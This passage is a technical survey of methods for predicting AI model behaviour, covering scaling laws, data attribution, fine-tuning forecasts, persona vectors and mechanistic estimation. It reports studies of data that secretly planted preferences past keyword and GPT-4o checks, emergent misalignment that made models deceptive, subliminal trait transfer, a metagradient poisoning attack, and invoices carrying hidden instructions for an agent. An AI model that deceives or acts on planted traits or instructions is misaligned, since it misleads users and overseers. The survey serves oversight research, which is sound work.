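In one test, researchers trained a small program to predict when GPT-3 models would fail at reformatting data. They then rejected any task that the program gave less than a 1% chance of success. This raised the share of correct answers from 55.2% to 69.2% and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. The program could make its predictions before GPT-3 ran, which saved the cost of running GPT-3 on the rejected tasks.

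A more general predictor, ADeLe, rates each question on 18 scales, such as how much knowledge or quantitative reasoning it requires, and uses these ratings to forecast whether a particular language model will answer correctly. Across 15 models and kinds of task that were not in its training data, its probabilities were within about two percentage points of the actual success rates on average. Given a question the model got right and one it got wrong, ADeLe assigned the first a higher chance of success 81% of the time. The newest models in this test came out well before 2026, and good results on test questions may not carry over to agents.

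People without such tools do much worse. In experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux that the paper describes, people's forecasts of whether an AI would succeed had an average squared error of about 0.25, no better than saying 50% every time. Many trusted the AI too much after it solved a problem that humans find hard, and too little after it failed at an easy one.

A system can perform badly and still be predictable. The paper gives the example of a program that sends customer complaints to one of five departments. If the program always chooses a wrong department, it is useless, but its failure is perfectly predictable.

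Another figure in this example appears to be wrong. The paper defines predictability here as the chance that the best predictor is right about whether the program will succeed, and gives 20% for a program that chooses departments at random. But that program fails 80% of the time, so someone who always predicted failure would be right 80% of the time without knowing anything about individual complaints. A predictor's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless people compare it with the accuracy of always guessing the most common result.

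### Scaling laws for a model's loss

Developers also want to predict models that they have not trained yet. Their main tool is the scaling law, a formula that relates a model's loss to its size and the amount of training data. The most common form, as given by Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the average loss on text the model has not trained on, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the lower limit that the loss approaches. Researchers find E, A, B, α and β by training many small models and fitting the formula to the results.

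Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations. If developers divide each compute budget between N and D in the best way, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by the same fraction every time compute increases tenfold. Suppose the small runs give these losses:

| Relative compute | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.80 |
| 10 | 2.60 |
| 100 | 2.44 |
| 1,000 | 2.31 (forecast) |

The loss falls by 0.20 and then by 0.16, which is 0.8 times as much. The next fall should be about 0.13, and the floor is 1.80.

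A small measurement error can make a large difference to forecasts at much higher compute. If the third loss were 2.43 instead of 2.44, the forecast for 1,000 units of compute would change by only 0.03. The forecast for a million units would fall from 2.06 to 1.97, and the estimated floor from 1.80 to 1.47.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues found this problem in practice. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and successfully forecast the loss of one with 268 million. But when they repeated the fit with separate samples of 128 runs at each size, the laws agreed near the data and had very different floors. The floor can even change which of two designs looks better. In a comparison of two ways to arrange a network's layers, the design that did worse in their tests was predicted to do better at much larger scales if each design had its own floor, but at no scale if both were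 assumed to have the same one.

Fitting a scaling law also takes careful tuning. Small models are sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, so researchers must find good settings at each size before comparing sizes. Lourie and colleagues could not find a reliable law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per size. The law was visible but imprecise with 64 combinations, and accurate with 256.

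Well-fitted laws can sometimes forecast much further. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to models that analyse particle physics data, then trained five more with up to 113 times as much compute as the largest in the fit. The forecasts of their loss were wrong by 0.26% on average and by 0.66% at most. These percentages look small partly because the total loss includes the floor. In the example above, a 0.66% error in the forecast of 2.31 would be about 3% of the loss above the floor.

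Errors in the design of the small runs can grow too. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) examined a common method for deciding how much data to use, in which researchers train models of several sizes at each compute budget and fit a curve to find the best size. If the range of sizes they try is centred further from the best size at larger budgets, the error in the recommended amount of data grows the further they extrapolate, so a test just beyond the fitted range might not reveal it.

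### Why abilities are harder to forecast than loss

Forecasts of a particular ability often have two steps. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) describes one version, which uses a scaling law to predict loss from compute and then an S-shaped curve to predict accuracy from loss. For a test with four options, the curve could be

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

where L₀ is the loss at the middle of the curve and k sets how steep it is. If k is 10 and L₀ is 2.3, the three small models in the example score about 25%, 29% and 40%. The forecast for the larger model is 60% with a loss of 2.31, but 65% with the loss of 2.29 that resulted from changing one measurement by 0.01. And k and L₀ are themselves hard to estimate if most of the small models are close to guessing.

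Many abilities don't follow such a curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined results on 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, accuracy fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend.

The results also depended on the details of the experiment. Measuring loss on a different collection of text reversed which training data seemed better for one task. On a test of common-sense questions, one research group found no steady trend, while another found a clear one. The 39% figure comes from one set of experiments, so it may not apply to other models and tasks. Better methods might also make more tasks predictable.

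Average loss may be a poor guide to how well a model will do on a task, because it combines very different predictions. One model could have a loss of 2 on every token, while another has a loss of 1 on half of them and 3 on the rest. Their average loss is the same, but they could perform very differently on a task that depends on the harder tokens. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore trained a neural network to forecast accuracy from the losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, it did 44% better on average than S-shaped curves based on average loss. But those curves are a weak method, and beating them does not show that the forecasts are accurate enough to rely on.

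Loss is more closely tied to ability when the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites evidence that models trained on the same data have similar abilities if they have the same loss, even if their sizes and designs differ. A developer can then use loss to choose between two designs without knowing what either will be able to do. This no longer works if the data changes, as it often does from one model to the next.

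Another approach is to forecast a success rate directly from compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested this on one benchmark. The forecasts were useful when the largest model in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. The error then levelled off at around 10% of the negative logarithm of the success rate. An error of this size puts the forecast between about 47% and 54% if the true rate is 50%, and between about 0.6% and 1.6% if it is 1%.

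*ScAn-Bench* (2026) tests methods of forecasting the loss of models trained with 20 times as much compute as those used to fit the forecast. It leaves out performance on particular tasks because that is too unpredictable. But an overseer who wants to know whether the next model will be able to write malware needs a forecast for that task. Even a good forecast of the average across training runs could mislead them if only some runs produce a model with the ability.

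### Predicting when a mechanism will appear

Some events inside a model during training are easier to forecast than its abilities. One example is the formation of induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If a document mentions "Dr Okafor" and "Dr" appears again later, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Okafor" next. Induction heads appear suddenly, early in training, and researchers have linked them to a model's ability to learn from examples in its context.

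Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of training steps before they appear is about

U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the number of text sequences in each batch and C is the length of each sequence in tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, induction heads should appear after about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. With 512 sequences they should appear after only about 780 steps, but by then the model will have processed about 410 million tokens.

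Predicting when induction heads form doesn't require the initial weights, the data order or the size of the model. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of their set-ups with two more seeds, and the timing changed little. A developer could use the law to decide when to save checkpoints. For example, the earliest public checkpoint of some OLMo models comes after 4 billion tokens, by which time induction heads have probably formed.

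The correlation between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens was 0.986, which makes the law look somewhat more accurate than it is. Both numbers depend on how many tokens are in each batch, which the researchers chose, so they would tend to rise together even if the law predicted the number of steps poorly. Aoyama and colleagues also say that the law holds over more than three orders of magnitude in model size, but the range they give, 50 million to 7 billion parameters, is only a factor of 140.

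The law has other limits. Induction heads did not form when sequences had 16 tokens or fewer, or when artificial training data contained too few reliable repetitions. Knowing when they form also helps little in predicting how good the final model will be. Changing the batch size to make them form earlier lowered the final loss up to a point, then raised it.

### Criteria for choosing a quantity

The choice should start from the decision that the prediction is meant to inform. Suppose a company is considering whether to let an AI agent pay invoices without human review. The share of invoices that the agent pays correctly is much more relevant to this decision than the model's loss. The company could forecast the loss fairly accurately, but that would hardly help it decide.

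The quantity should also be stable across seeds. If the agent's developer trained several versions that differ only in their seeds, the company can check whether they all pay about the same share correctly. If the company has only one version, it can test that one, but it should not assume that the next version will behave the same way.

The outcome has to be easy enough to measure repeatedly, because the agent and its work will change. The company can automatically compare payments with its purchase orders, but it would need a person to judge whether the agent had misled a supplier. An easier measure, such as the number of complaints from suppliers, is useful only if the company has checked that it rises and falls with how often the agent misleads them.

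The quantity must distinguish serious errors from minor ones. If the agent pays 99% of 10,000 invoices correctly, the 100 errors could all be payments that were a day late, or they could all be payments to criminals who had hidden instructions in their invoices. The company should therefore count these two kinds of error separately. It should also keep a separate count for conditions in which mistakes are likely to be serious, such as invoices from new suppliers.

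Dividing the results more finely makes each estimate less certain. With 100 errors in 10,000 invoices, the 95% range for the error rate is about 0.8% to 1.2%. If only 200 of the invoices come from new suppliers and two of those have errors, the range is about 0.1% to 3.6%. Very rare errors may not appear in the sample. If the range is too wide for the company to make a decision, it can limit the possible loss instead. A limit of $1,000 per invoice for new suppliers would keep the total loss on those 200 to at most $200,000 however the agent behaved, as long as it could not get around the limit.

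## Predicting what training data will do

A developer can find out what a group of documents did to a model by training it again without them, but testing 50,000 examples one at a time would take 50,000 training runs. Someone who knows the starting model and the data can sometimes get the answer with less computation. After a run, they can calculate how the trained model would have differed with slightly different data. Before a run, they can forecast the result from how the starting model responds to the data, but such forecasts have been much less accurate.

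### Giving each example an importance

Data attribution means estimating how a trained model's behaviour depends on particular training examples. The usual method gives every example a number v, its importance, which multiplies the example's contribution to the training updates. An importance of 1 means training as usual, 0 means leaving the example out, and 0.5 means giving it half its normal effect. The model's behaviour is then a function of the whole list of importances:

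f(v) = φ(A(v))

Here A is the training procedure, including the starting weights and the data order, and φ is a measurement of the trained model, such as its loss on one test question. Calculating f for a new list would mean training again, so data attribution uses a straight-line approximation, or first-order expansion:

f(v) ≈ f(1) + Σ gᵢ(vᵢ − 1)

f(1) is the result of the original run, in which every importance was 1. Each gᵢ is the influence of example i, the rate at which the result changes with that example's importance. To forecast the effect of removing several examples, the predictor subtracts their influences from f(1).

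The learner with one weight is small enough to check this by hand. Each lesson now moves its weight by 0.5v(y − w). Suppose it starts at 0 and has the targets 1, 0 and 1. Its weight goes to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.625, and it answers "yes" because 0.625 is above 0.4. In terms of the three importances, the final weight is

f(v) = 0.5v₁(1 − 0.5v₂)(1 − 0.5v₃) + 0.5v₃

and the influences of the three examples are 0.125, −0.125 and 0.375.

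| Examples removed | Forecast of final weight | Actual final weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.375 | 0.5 |

The forecasts for single examples are exact because this learner's final weight changes linearly with the importance of any one example. In a real network they would only be approximate. The forecasts for pairs are wrong even here, because the examples interact. Removing example 2 alone raises the final weight by 0.125, but removing it when example 3 is also missing raises the weight by 0.25, because example 3 halves any earlier difference in the weight. Without examples 2 and 3, the forecast answer is "no" but the actual answer is "yes".

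### A derivative through the whole run

The list of influences is a metagradient, a derivative of the final result with respect to choices that someone made before training. A predictor can calculate it by working backwards through the run. For the three lessons:

1. Start with a factor of 1, because a change in the final weight changes the result by the same amount.
2. Before lesson 3, the weight was 0.25, so the lesson added 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375. Its influence is 0.375. It also halved any earlier difference, so the factor falls to 0.5.
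3. Before lesson 2, the weight was 0.5, so the lesson added 0.5 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.25. Its influence is 0.5 × −0.25 = −0.125, and the factor falls to 0.25.
4. Before lesson 1, the weight was 0, so the lesson added 0.5. Its influence is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

One backward pass through training gives the influence of every example. But the pass needs the model's state before each training step, in reverse order, and storing every state of a large model would take too much space. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) solves this with an algorithm named REPLAY, which saves a few checkpoints and recomputes the other states.

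Suppose a run has 1,000 steps. REPLAY trains the model once and saves every hundredth state. It then goes back to step 900 and repeats the final hundred steps, saving every tenth state. From step 990, it repeats the final ten steps and saves every state. It works backwards through those ten steps, deletes their saved states, and moves on to the ten steps before. It holds about 30 states at a time and does about four training runs' worth of steps. The method works only if training is deterministic.

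Even an exact metagradient can be useless. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training procedures, many of the derivatives were infinite, and the derivatives generally didn't help improve the training set-up. A derivative is a good guide only if the result changes smoothly, so that doubling a small change in a training example's importance roughly doubles its effect. The researchers made training smoother with adjustments such as a wider network, a different position for one type of layer, and smaller final outputs. The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the best.

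Training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting model also gives smoothness, which fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that training is most sensitive at the very beginning. But the method then can't measure the influence of anything in those early steps. Because the method can depend on how the model was trained, an auditor may be unable to apply it to a model whose developer trained it in the ordinary way.

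### How accurate the calculation is

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) used REPLAY to calculate exact influences and tested the resulting forecasts on three tasks. They trained ResNet-9, a small image-recognition network, on 50,000 photographs. They also fine-tuned two language models, GPT-2 (125 million parameters) on Wikipedia text and Gemma-2B (about two billion) on examples of following instructions. For each task, they removed random sets of training examples, retrained the model without them, and compared its loss on individual test examples with the forecast.

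When 1% of the training data was removed, the rank correlation between MAGIC's forecasts and the actual losses was 0.96 for ResNet-9 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B. For TRAK and EK-FAC, two leading methods that approximate the influence of training data, the correlation was only 0.25 for ResNet-9, and their forecasts for Gemma-2B were no better than guessing. If the losses roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.96 means that a method can tell which of two retrained models has the higher loss about 91% of the time, compared with about 58% for a correlation of 0.25.

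MAGIC's forecasts were also close to the actual losses in absolute terms, while those of TRAK and EK-FAC were not of the right order of magnitude. MAGIC was also the fastest for a single test question. On ResNet-9 it took about 15 minutes on one GPU, three to five times as long as training the model, and the other two methods took 20 to 100 times as long as MAGIC. But MAGIC needs a new backward pass for every question, so 500 questions would take as long as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs. That rules it out for the whole training run of a frontier model. It is more realistic for fine-tuning, which both language-model tests used.

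### This run or a new one

The high correlations depend on what the researchers chose to predict. Earlier researchers tried to predict how a new model would behave, on average, if it were trained on different data with a fresh seed. Ilyas and Engstrom predict how one particular model would have behaved if its data had been different but its starting weights, data order and other random choices had stayed the same.

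For a new run, the average squared error of any forecast f̂ has two parts:

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f)

A better method can reduce the first part of the forecast error to zero. The second part is the variation between seeds, which knowing more about the data can't remove. For a particular run with the seed and everything else fixed, the second part is zero, so a perfect forecast is possible in principle.

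The difference matters most when the effect is small. Suppose removing a document raises a model's loss on one question by 0.01, and the loss has a standard deviation of 0.05 between seeds. With fresh seeds, the formula that Kirouane and Petrocheilos used gives about 525 runs with the document and 525 without to detect the effect reliably. With a fixed seed and deterministic training, one run with the document and one without would measure the effect exactly, but only for that seed. A predictor that forecast single runs exactly could also forecast the average new run by averaging its forecasts over many seeds, but a forecast of the average can't be converted into a forecast for one run.

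These experiments keep everything else the same by giving a removed example an importance of 0 but keeping its place in the batch. If a developer instead deleted a document from the files and started again, many ordinary programs would put the later examples into different batches. Even with Gensyn's data loader, everything after the deleted document would shift. MAGIC did not try to predict runs whose data order had changed.

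### Saving runs when there are many questions

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to reduce the computation needed for hundreds of test questions. One backward pass can measure a weighted combination of questions as easily as a single question, so they measured 50 or 100 combinations instead of 500 separate questions and estimated the individual influences from those. Each combination also needs an extra forward pass, so total computation falls somewhat less than the number of backward passes does.

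The loss of accuracy was large:

| Method for 500 questions | Backward passes | Correlation, ResNet-9 | Correlation, small language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

SPELL is the version designed to forecast the effect of removing data, here 1% of the training set. A companion method, MAGE, recovered the table of influences much more closely. With 100 passes on ResNet-9, its overall error was only 16%, but its correlation was 0.34. The overall error depends mainly on questions with large influences. If one question's influences are ten times another's, the same percentage error on the first counts a hundred times as much.

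Measuring 50 of the ResNet-9 questions directly and using the results to estimate all 500 gave a correlation of 0.22, so SPELL improves on this for someone who needs every answer. But an overseer who cares about only a few questions would do better to use the passes to measure those directly, which gives nearly exact forecasts.

### Where a straight line fails

The straight-line approximation gets worse as the predictor removes more data. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, MAGIC's correlation for ResNet-9 fell from 0.91 to 0.78 when the share of removed images rose from 1% to 5%, but it did not fall for the fine-tuned language model.

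All these tests removed examples at random. A random 1% of a large collection will seldom include every document on one subject, but someone investigating a model may want to know what would happen without all of an artist's work, or without any chemistry papers. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, points out that adding up separate influences may fail for just such related examples. If ten documents state the same fact, removing any one may change nothing, even though removing all ten removes the fact.

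Chosen data can also have far more effect than random data. Engstrom and colleagues used metagradients to alter a small fraction of an image collection, which reduced the accuracy of a network trained on it from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack had reduced it only to 91%. Accurate forecasts of the effect of removing random data are therefore weak evidence that the effect of data chosen to do harm can be predicted.

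A predictor can improve the approximation by adding terms for interactions. In the three-lesson example, adding the interaction between examples 2 and 3 (0.125) to the forecast of 0.375 gives the correct value, 0.5. But a collection with a trillion examples has about 5 × 10²³ pairs, too many to store an interaction for each. Gunn avoids this by slightly changing the importance of all the examples at once, in many random directions, and recording how the trained model responds each time, including the curvature of the response. Combining these records gives an estimate for any small group of examples. Unlike MAGIC, this method doesn't require knowing the test questions beforehand.

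Gunn tested the method on microgpt, a tiny language model that learns to generate people's names. He removed all 18 names containing the letter "x" and forecast the loss on the name "max". Approximations that included curvature were much closer to the actual loss than a straight-line approximation.

The accuracy guarantee assumes that interactions among groups of examples shrink very quickly as the groups get larger. This seemed to hold for microgpt, but Gunn did not test how it changes with the size of the model or the data. With the constants in his proof, meeting even a fairly loose target (ε = 0.1, with 95% confidence) would take about 60,000 random directions, each requiring more computation than a training run. The experiment used 500, so the proof may greatly overstate how many the method needs in practice.

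### Forecasts before fine-tuning

A developer who is about to fine-tune a model has the starting weights and the new data, but no completed run to work backwards through. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, propose a forecast that needs no training at all:

1. Run each training example through the starting model and record its activations, the numbers that its layers produce, at the last token.
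2. Average these over all the examples, separately for each layer.
3. Ask the starting model some test questions. While it answers, add the averages, multiplied by a strength α, to its activations.
4. Count how often it shows the behaviour in question.

They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, a language model with about 14 billion parameters, on text that looked harmless but carried a hidden preference for pandas, the UK, Ronald Reagan or New York City. Keyword searches and a check by GPT-4o found nothing suspicious in it. They then asked the model for its favourite animal, leader or place:

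| Preference | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were good. The forecast for Reagan had the right direction but missed most of the change, and the one for New York had the wrong direction. On average, the four forecasts were off by about 40 percentage points, while predicting no change would have been off by 46. In a larger Qwen model, the preference for pandas rose to 63.4%, compared with a forecast of 23.2%.

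Fine-tuning on ordinary data reduced the preference for New York even further, to 0.8%. The hidden preference may therefore have pushed the model slightly in the expected direction, while some general effect of fine-tuning pushed it much further the other way. The forecast cannot include such an effect. It also omits the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, so α has to stand in for both.

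Choosing α is a serious problem. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, so these are not blind forecasts. With averages taken over just four examples, raising α from 2 to 3 lowered the forecast for Reagan from 17.6% to 0%, because the model stopped producing sensible text.

They also tested whether the method could forecast how often a model would give unsafe answers after fine-tuning on each of two sets of instructions and two sets of computer code. The forecast rates were 47.3% and 52.1% for the instructions and about 45% for each set of code. The actual rates were 41.9% and 44.9% for the instructions and 45.4% and 47.9% for the code. A developer who used the forecasts to choose the safer kind of data would have chosen code, but the instructions led to fewer unsafe answers.

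A forecast for Qwen3-14B took about eight minutes on one GPU, while fine-tuning took between 28 and 42 minutes. A developer with only one dataset to check might as well fine-tune a copy and test it. Forecasting would be more useful for screening hundreds of datasets, if it can rank them correctly.

### Persona vectors

A persona vector isolates one trait, such as dishonesty or flattery, whereas averaging all the activations mixes that trait with everything else in the data. To find the vector, researchers take a model's average activations when it shows the trait and subtract its average activations when it doesn't. The result is a direction in the space of activations. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 and proposed using them to flag training data that would change a model's character. If the responses in a dataset lie further along the flattery direction than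 the model's own responses, fine-tuning on them should make the model more flattering.

For this to work, a direction has to keep its meaning while the weights change, and there is some evidence that it does. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors for four traits from early checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. Adding these vectors to the activations of the finished chat model still changed how strongly it showed the traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found a case in which the standard method could not extract a direction from a model, but a vector from a related fine-tuned version worked. The paper leaves open whether its wider map of traits would still hold after fine-tuning or apply to other models.

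These experiments test steering, changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. Forecasting the effect of training also requires estimating how far training will move the model along that direction, and Reagan's rise to 98.4% shows how badly a method can underestimate this. The forecast must also include a vector for the trait that changes. For example, a developer who checks a dataset of financial advice only for flattery will not notice that it makes the model dishonest.

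### Narrow data with broad effects

Some fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the data. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training language models to write insecure code could make them give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions, an effect they named emergent misalignment. This effect is hard to forecast by reading the data, because a dataset of insecure code contains no answers on other subjects.

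*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced the effect by training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the misaligned model with an honesty vector from the original model reduced the misaligned rate to 24.2% with one version of the method and 20.8% with another. The old direction therefore kept much of its meaning after training, though steering along it did not undo all of the damage.

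Emergent misalignment is also uneven, since a fine-tuned model may answer some unrelated questions badly and others well. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the starting model contains information about which questions it will later answer badly. Its activations on the test questions could predict detailed alignment scores after the narrow fine-tuning. The researchers also tried several learning schedules for one dataset, but found no clear case in which the model learned the narrow task equally well without such broad harm.

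A predictor therefore needs both the starting model and the data. Llama-3.3-70B gave no misaligned answers in this test before it was trained on the financial advice, so those answers gave no sign of the change. The advice alone isn't enough to predict which unrelated answers will change, because that depends partly on how the starting model represents the questions.

The comparison should also include harmless data. In Wang and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on insecure code raised Qwen3-14B's rate of unsafe answers from 40.8% to 45.4%, but fine-tuning on secure code raised it to 47.9%. They measured how often the model complied with harmful requests, which is not the usual test for emergent misalignment. Still, someone who had tested only the insecure code would probably have attributed the whole increase to the insecurity.

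### A preference hidden in numbers

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their set-up. A teacher model, instructed to be obsessed with cats, continues sequences of numbers. A student model then trains on those numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats.

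The effect appeared when the teacher and the student had the same starting model. A toy model with two weights, a and b, suggests why this could matter. Its output on a number task is a + 2b, and its liking for cats is a. The teacher started at a = 0 and b = 0, then acquired a liking for cats, so a is now 1 and its output on the task is 1. Two students train to copy that output:

| | Student with the teacher's start | Student with another start |
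|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | a = 0, b = 0 | a = 0, b = 1 |
| Starting output | 0 | 2 |
| Weights after training | a = 0.2, b = 0.4 | a = −0.2, b = 0.6 |
| Final output | 1 | 1 |

Two student models learn a task perfectly from the same teacher's output, but one comes to like cats and the other to dislike them. A student with the same starting weights as the teacher differs from it only by what the teacher has since learned, so copying the teacher's output, even on an unrelated task, tends to move the student's weights in the direction the teacher's moved. If the student started from different weights, the gap between their outputs comes partly from other differences, and closing it can move the student's preferences either way.

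A filter that checks only the numbers cannot distinguish these two cases. Predicting the outcome would require knowing which model produced the data, what traits it had, and whether the student shares its starting weights. Shared starting weights may not be strictly necessary in real networks, because Wang and colleagues cite later work in which traits also passed between different models.

According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, the effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. The datasets that gave Qwen3-14B its preferences for pandas and Reagan were of the same general type.

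The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. If this is right, knowing the starting model and the data is not enough to predict the result, because the same data could pass on a trait under LoRA but not under full fine-tuning. The results for Qwen3-14B cannot settle the question, because Wang and colleagues used LoRA for all four preferences. The results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cannot settle it either, because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works.

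## Predicting from the model's weights and reasoning

If a model's history, including its training, is missing or too long to use, a predictor can in principle use the model's weights and context instead. Running the model gives a single reply. Its average behaviour over billions of possible inputs has to be estimated from a sample or worked out from the weights, because no one can run them all. For reasoning models, which write out many steps before answering, a predictor can also use the steps from one run to forecast what the model would do if someone asked again or changed the question.

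### Calculating an average without samples

Mechanistic estimation means calculating a network's average behaviour from its weights, without running it on sample inputs. The simplest case is a single unit that applies ReLU, a common function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. If the input x follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), the average output is

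E[ReLU(x)] = ∫₀^∞ x · e^(−x²/2) / √(2π) dx = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399

Sampling converges much more slowly. The output has a variance of 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.341, so the average of N random draws has a standard error of √(0.341/N). Reducing this error to 1% of the mean takes about 21,000 draws, and each further decimal digit of accuracy takes a hundred times as many.

If the input is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average is

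μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area to the left of it. The difficulty begins in the second layer, because the outputs of the first layer are no longer normal and may depend on each other.

Suppose the first layer has two units, a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), and the second layer's two units calculate ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(a + b − 1). Treating a and b as unrelated gives a − b a variance of 0.68. But a and b are never positive at the same time, and allowing for this raises the variance to 1. The formula then gives the exact average for the second layer's first unit. It is still wrong for the other unit, because the formula assumes a bell curve and the distribution of a + b is lopsided.

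| What the estimate takes into account | ReLU(a − b) | ReLU(a + b − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Means and variances of a and b | 0.329 | 0.238 |
| Also how a and b vary together | 0.399 | 0.153 |
| Also lopsidedness | 0.399 | 0.165 |
| True average | 0.399 | 0.167 |

### Cumulant propagation

The quantities in the table are cumulants, numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness, including any that several units share. For a normal distribution, or bell curve, every cumulant above the second order is zero, so the higher ones describe how far a distribution departs from normal.

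Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, carried such estimates through whole networks. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and then applies a function such as ReLU to each result. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose the highest order of cumulant to track, K, and write down the cumulants of the input. For standard normal inputs, each variance is 1 and everything else is 0.
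2. At each multiplication by weights, update the cumulants exactly. If Σ is the table of covariances and W the weights, the new table is WΣWᵀ. Third-order cumulants need three copies of W in the same way.
3. At each ReLU, replace the function with a series of polynomials and use the first terms to estimate the new cumulants.
4. At the last layer, read off the means.

The third step needs a correction. In a wide random network, two different units are only weakly correlated, so dropping the later terms of the series adds little error to their covariance. But a unit is perfectly correlated with itself, so dropping them would leave an error in its variance that doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues therefore use a separate calculation for cumulants that involve the same unit more than once. When they left out this correction and a smaller one, the method stopped improving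 with width.

Memory use grows quickly with K. A layer of 256 units has about 65,000 pairs, 17 million triples and 4.3 billion groups of four. Some of these are duplicates, and Wu and colleagues found a compressed form that cuts storage by a factor of about the network's width when K is 3 or more. Even with this compression, a predictor with a fixed memory budget soon has to stop increasing K.

They tested the method on ReLU networks with random weights and up to 256 units per layer, using about 17 billion samples per network to find the true averages. At a width of 256 and equal computation, the best versions' squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller for four. With eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling once K reached 4. They also proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough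 target error, the best version needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the width. The proof covers polynomial functions but not ReLU.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In actual running time the method was often slower than sampling, because nobody has optimised it for the hardware.

Depth is a more basic problem, since errors build up from layer to layer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit where Wu and colleagues did this work, set up a public contest for better methods, which also allowed sampling. The networks in the first main round were 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, and the computing budget allowed about 65,000 runs of each. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations on sampling. For the second round, with entries due by 17 October 2026, the organisers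 made the networks wider and shallower to give cumulant methods a better chance.

In *predicting a network without running*, the contestant jamesrahenry describes how another team replaced every approximation in the standard formula method with the true value. Even that version would have placed only about fifth. The account is informal, but if it is right, better approximations alone would not have won the round.

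### Why trained networks are harder

An untrained network has no history, and an overseer has no use for its average output on random noise. Cumulant propagation works on such a network because random weights make most units nearly independent and most distributions nearly normal. Training changes this. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that particular high-order cumulants can become important in a trained network, and that a method that tracks only the low orders will miss them.

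Results for trained networks are much more limited. Wu and colleagues cite work from 2022 that used means and covariances to train small image classifiers. They also trained an 8-unit-wide network to imitate a 16-unit-wide one with random weights, reducing an error they calculated rather than estimated from samples. This worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, and they suggest that the estimates became less reliable as the weights stopped being random. ARC has also reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the final layer of weights is trained. When it announced the contest, ARC wrote that good estimates are hard to design even for tiny trained networks.

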